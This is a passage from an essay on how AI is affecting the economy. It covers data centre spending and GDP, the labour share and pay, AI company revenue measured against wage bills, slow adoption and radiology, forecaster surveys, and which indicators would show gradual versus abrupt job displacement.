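The clearest effect of AI on output comes from building data centres. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated this effect using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) assumes that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports and finds that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to 0.6 percent. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation. These figures may be too low, because the model's estimates come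 from calm periods and can understate effects, as Furman notes in *What If?*.

This boom could also be hiding some displacement. Furman estimates that the boom lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise unemployment by roughly half a point while workers adjust. If both estimates are right, the boom would cancel more than half of that rise until the spending ended. McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers avoids this problem, since a general boom should help both groups.

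The labour share fell from 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Average pay per hour, measured in what businesses produce, is output per hour times the labour share, so a drop of this size lowers pay by 1.7 percent unless productivity rises. Keeping hourly pay level over those three quarters took good productivity growth, about 2.3 percent a year. But the share was falling long before language models, and a few quarters of data can't show that AI has become the cause.

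Pay within occupations has hardly responded to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with one employer, but showed no clear pattern among young new hires. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in exposed jobs, so some of the adjustment could be missing from these data.

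### AI revenue against the wage bill

Hanson prefers to compare spending on machines with spending on workers. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. Forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP, which implies an American economy of about $34 trillion. If workers receive half of it, the wage bill is $17 trillion:

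$100 billion / $17 trillion = about 0.6 percent, or 1/170

Both companies sell worldwide, so the world's wage bill is the fairer comparison. Epoch AI's figures for *GATE* imply that it is $50 trillion, and the two companies' combined revenue is 0.2 percent of that.

The fraction leaves out Google, Microsoft and everyone else who sells AI, so the true figure is higher. It also counts spending that replaces no one's pay, such as a programmer's subscription to a coding tool. And it understates how much labour AI replaces when AI does the work for less money. If a program answers for 50 cents a question that used to cost $5 of a clerk's time, spending on clerks falls by $5 but spending on AI rises by only 50 cents.

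On this measure, Hanson's 2016 judgment that people were far more valuable than robots still holds by a wide margin, but the rate of change gives it less support. If the revenue doubled every year and wages stayed level, it would reach a tenth of the world's wage bill in under six years. The $840 billion going into data centres is more than eight times the two companies' revenue, which suggests that investors expect growth of roughly that kind, although the data centres also do other work. That spending is also half the threshold in Hanson's hardware bet, which was 5 percent of the economy, although the bet concerned the size of the hardware industry by 2025.

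### Slow adoption or a delayed break

Radiology is the standard example of a job that AI has been slow to replace. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that hospitals are short of radiologists. Software can find a tumour on a scan, but a radiologist also checks the patient's history, judges how urgent the case is, talks to colleagues and signs the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together.

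Furman's own career suggests that bundling tasks into jobs can keep an occupation in existence without preserving the number of people in it. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that AI could do 95 percent of what he did as a junior member of the Council of Economic Advisers, where he mostly analysed data and wrote memos. It could not do his later job as chair, which consisted largely of meetings, briefings and testimony. He thinks about ten people with AI could now produce most of what the council's 35 staff produced then. Some human work remained in each job, but ten people could take on the human parts of all 35.

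He adds that a neighbouring White House office hires the same kind of junior staff to run meetings and build coalitions, and that most of them are probably safer from AI than the council's senior economists. Exposure scores based on job titles would miss this difference. Such errors mix exposed workers with unexposed ones, which tends to make any real effect look smaller.

The other reason for calm is that adoption takes time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI is transformative but will spread the way electricity did, as people work out products, habits and rules for it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that self-improving AI could break the pattern. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports that about 18 percent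 of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that executives describe AI use as already common but shallow, and that they perceive larger productivity gains than their firms can measure.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If most firms barely use AI, four years of little change are weak evidence of what it will do once they use it heavily. METR's measurements show models improving much faster than firms are adopting them, so the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for is growing, and a firm that reorganises could close much of that gap at once. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, told Transformer that nobody knows the limit of these abilities. Korinek adds that machines may learn any newly invented job faster than displaced workers can, which would leave people no jobs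 to move to. History offers little guidance on this, because earlier machines stopped improving at new tasks while there were still many that only people could do.

Slow adoption delays a break in economic trends, but would rule one out only if firms always took decades to reorganise. Electric motors needed new factory buildings, whereas firms can use language models over their existing internet connections, and people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Building trust, settling liability and rearranging work among people remain slow.

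Specialists now take the possibility of a break from past trends somewhat more seriously. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* (Wilkins 2026) reports that all three groups expected significant progress in AI and agreed that faster progress would mean lower employment. Economists gave a 47 percent chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, meaning systems that can run semi-autonomous laboratories, write high-quality novels and complete complex projects under supervision. The employment forecasts were for given scenarios, and such forecasts are easier to make than forecasts of when a scenario will arrive.

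### Findings that separate the predictions

Low unemployment, ordinary output growth and a slowly falling labour share are consistent with all three views. Amodei's forecast has not come true, but this is also consistent with all three because its five-year period runs until 2030.

The age pattern is more informative because a break already under way should reach experienced workers in exposed jobs, but their employment has grown. Together with the 2 percent annual decline in call centres, this is good evidence that no general break had started by mid-2026. The evidence fits gradual displacement, in which machines take the simplest work first, so firms hire fewer beginners.

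Employment trends in the next age group will be harder to interpret. In one version of the Stanford sample, employment of people aged 26 to 30 also fell behind, by about 7 percentage points in the most exposed jobs, though adjusting for education removes nearly all of that gap. People who weren't hired at 24 in 2023 are 27 in 2026, so the gap will spread to older age groups even if AI never learns to do more experienced people's work. Dismissals of experienced staff would be a much clearer sign that AI is replacing them than a fall in their numbers.

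Pay is the best place to look for a rise before a fall, because people who do the tasks that stay scarce should earn more, as the treatment providers do in the clinic example. Amodei described this phase in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. Payroll data show more jobs for experienced workers in occupations where AI complements people, but no clear premium in their base pay. Either the phase has hardly begun, or employers are paying the premium in bonuses and shares.

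Data on AI revenue can show whether displacement is gradual or abrupt sooner than employment data can, because firms usually pay for a machine before they stop hiring. AI revenue is 1/500 of the world's wage bill. If that share doubled three more times, it would still be under 2 percent, which is consistent with gradual displacement. After another three doublings it would be nearly 13 percent, and the two views would predict different labour markets.
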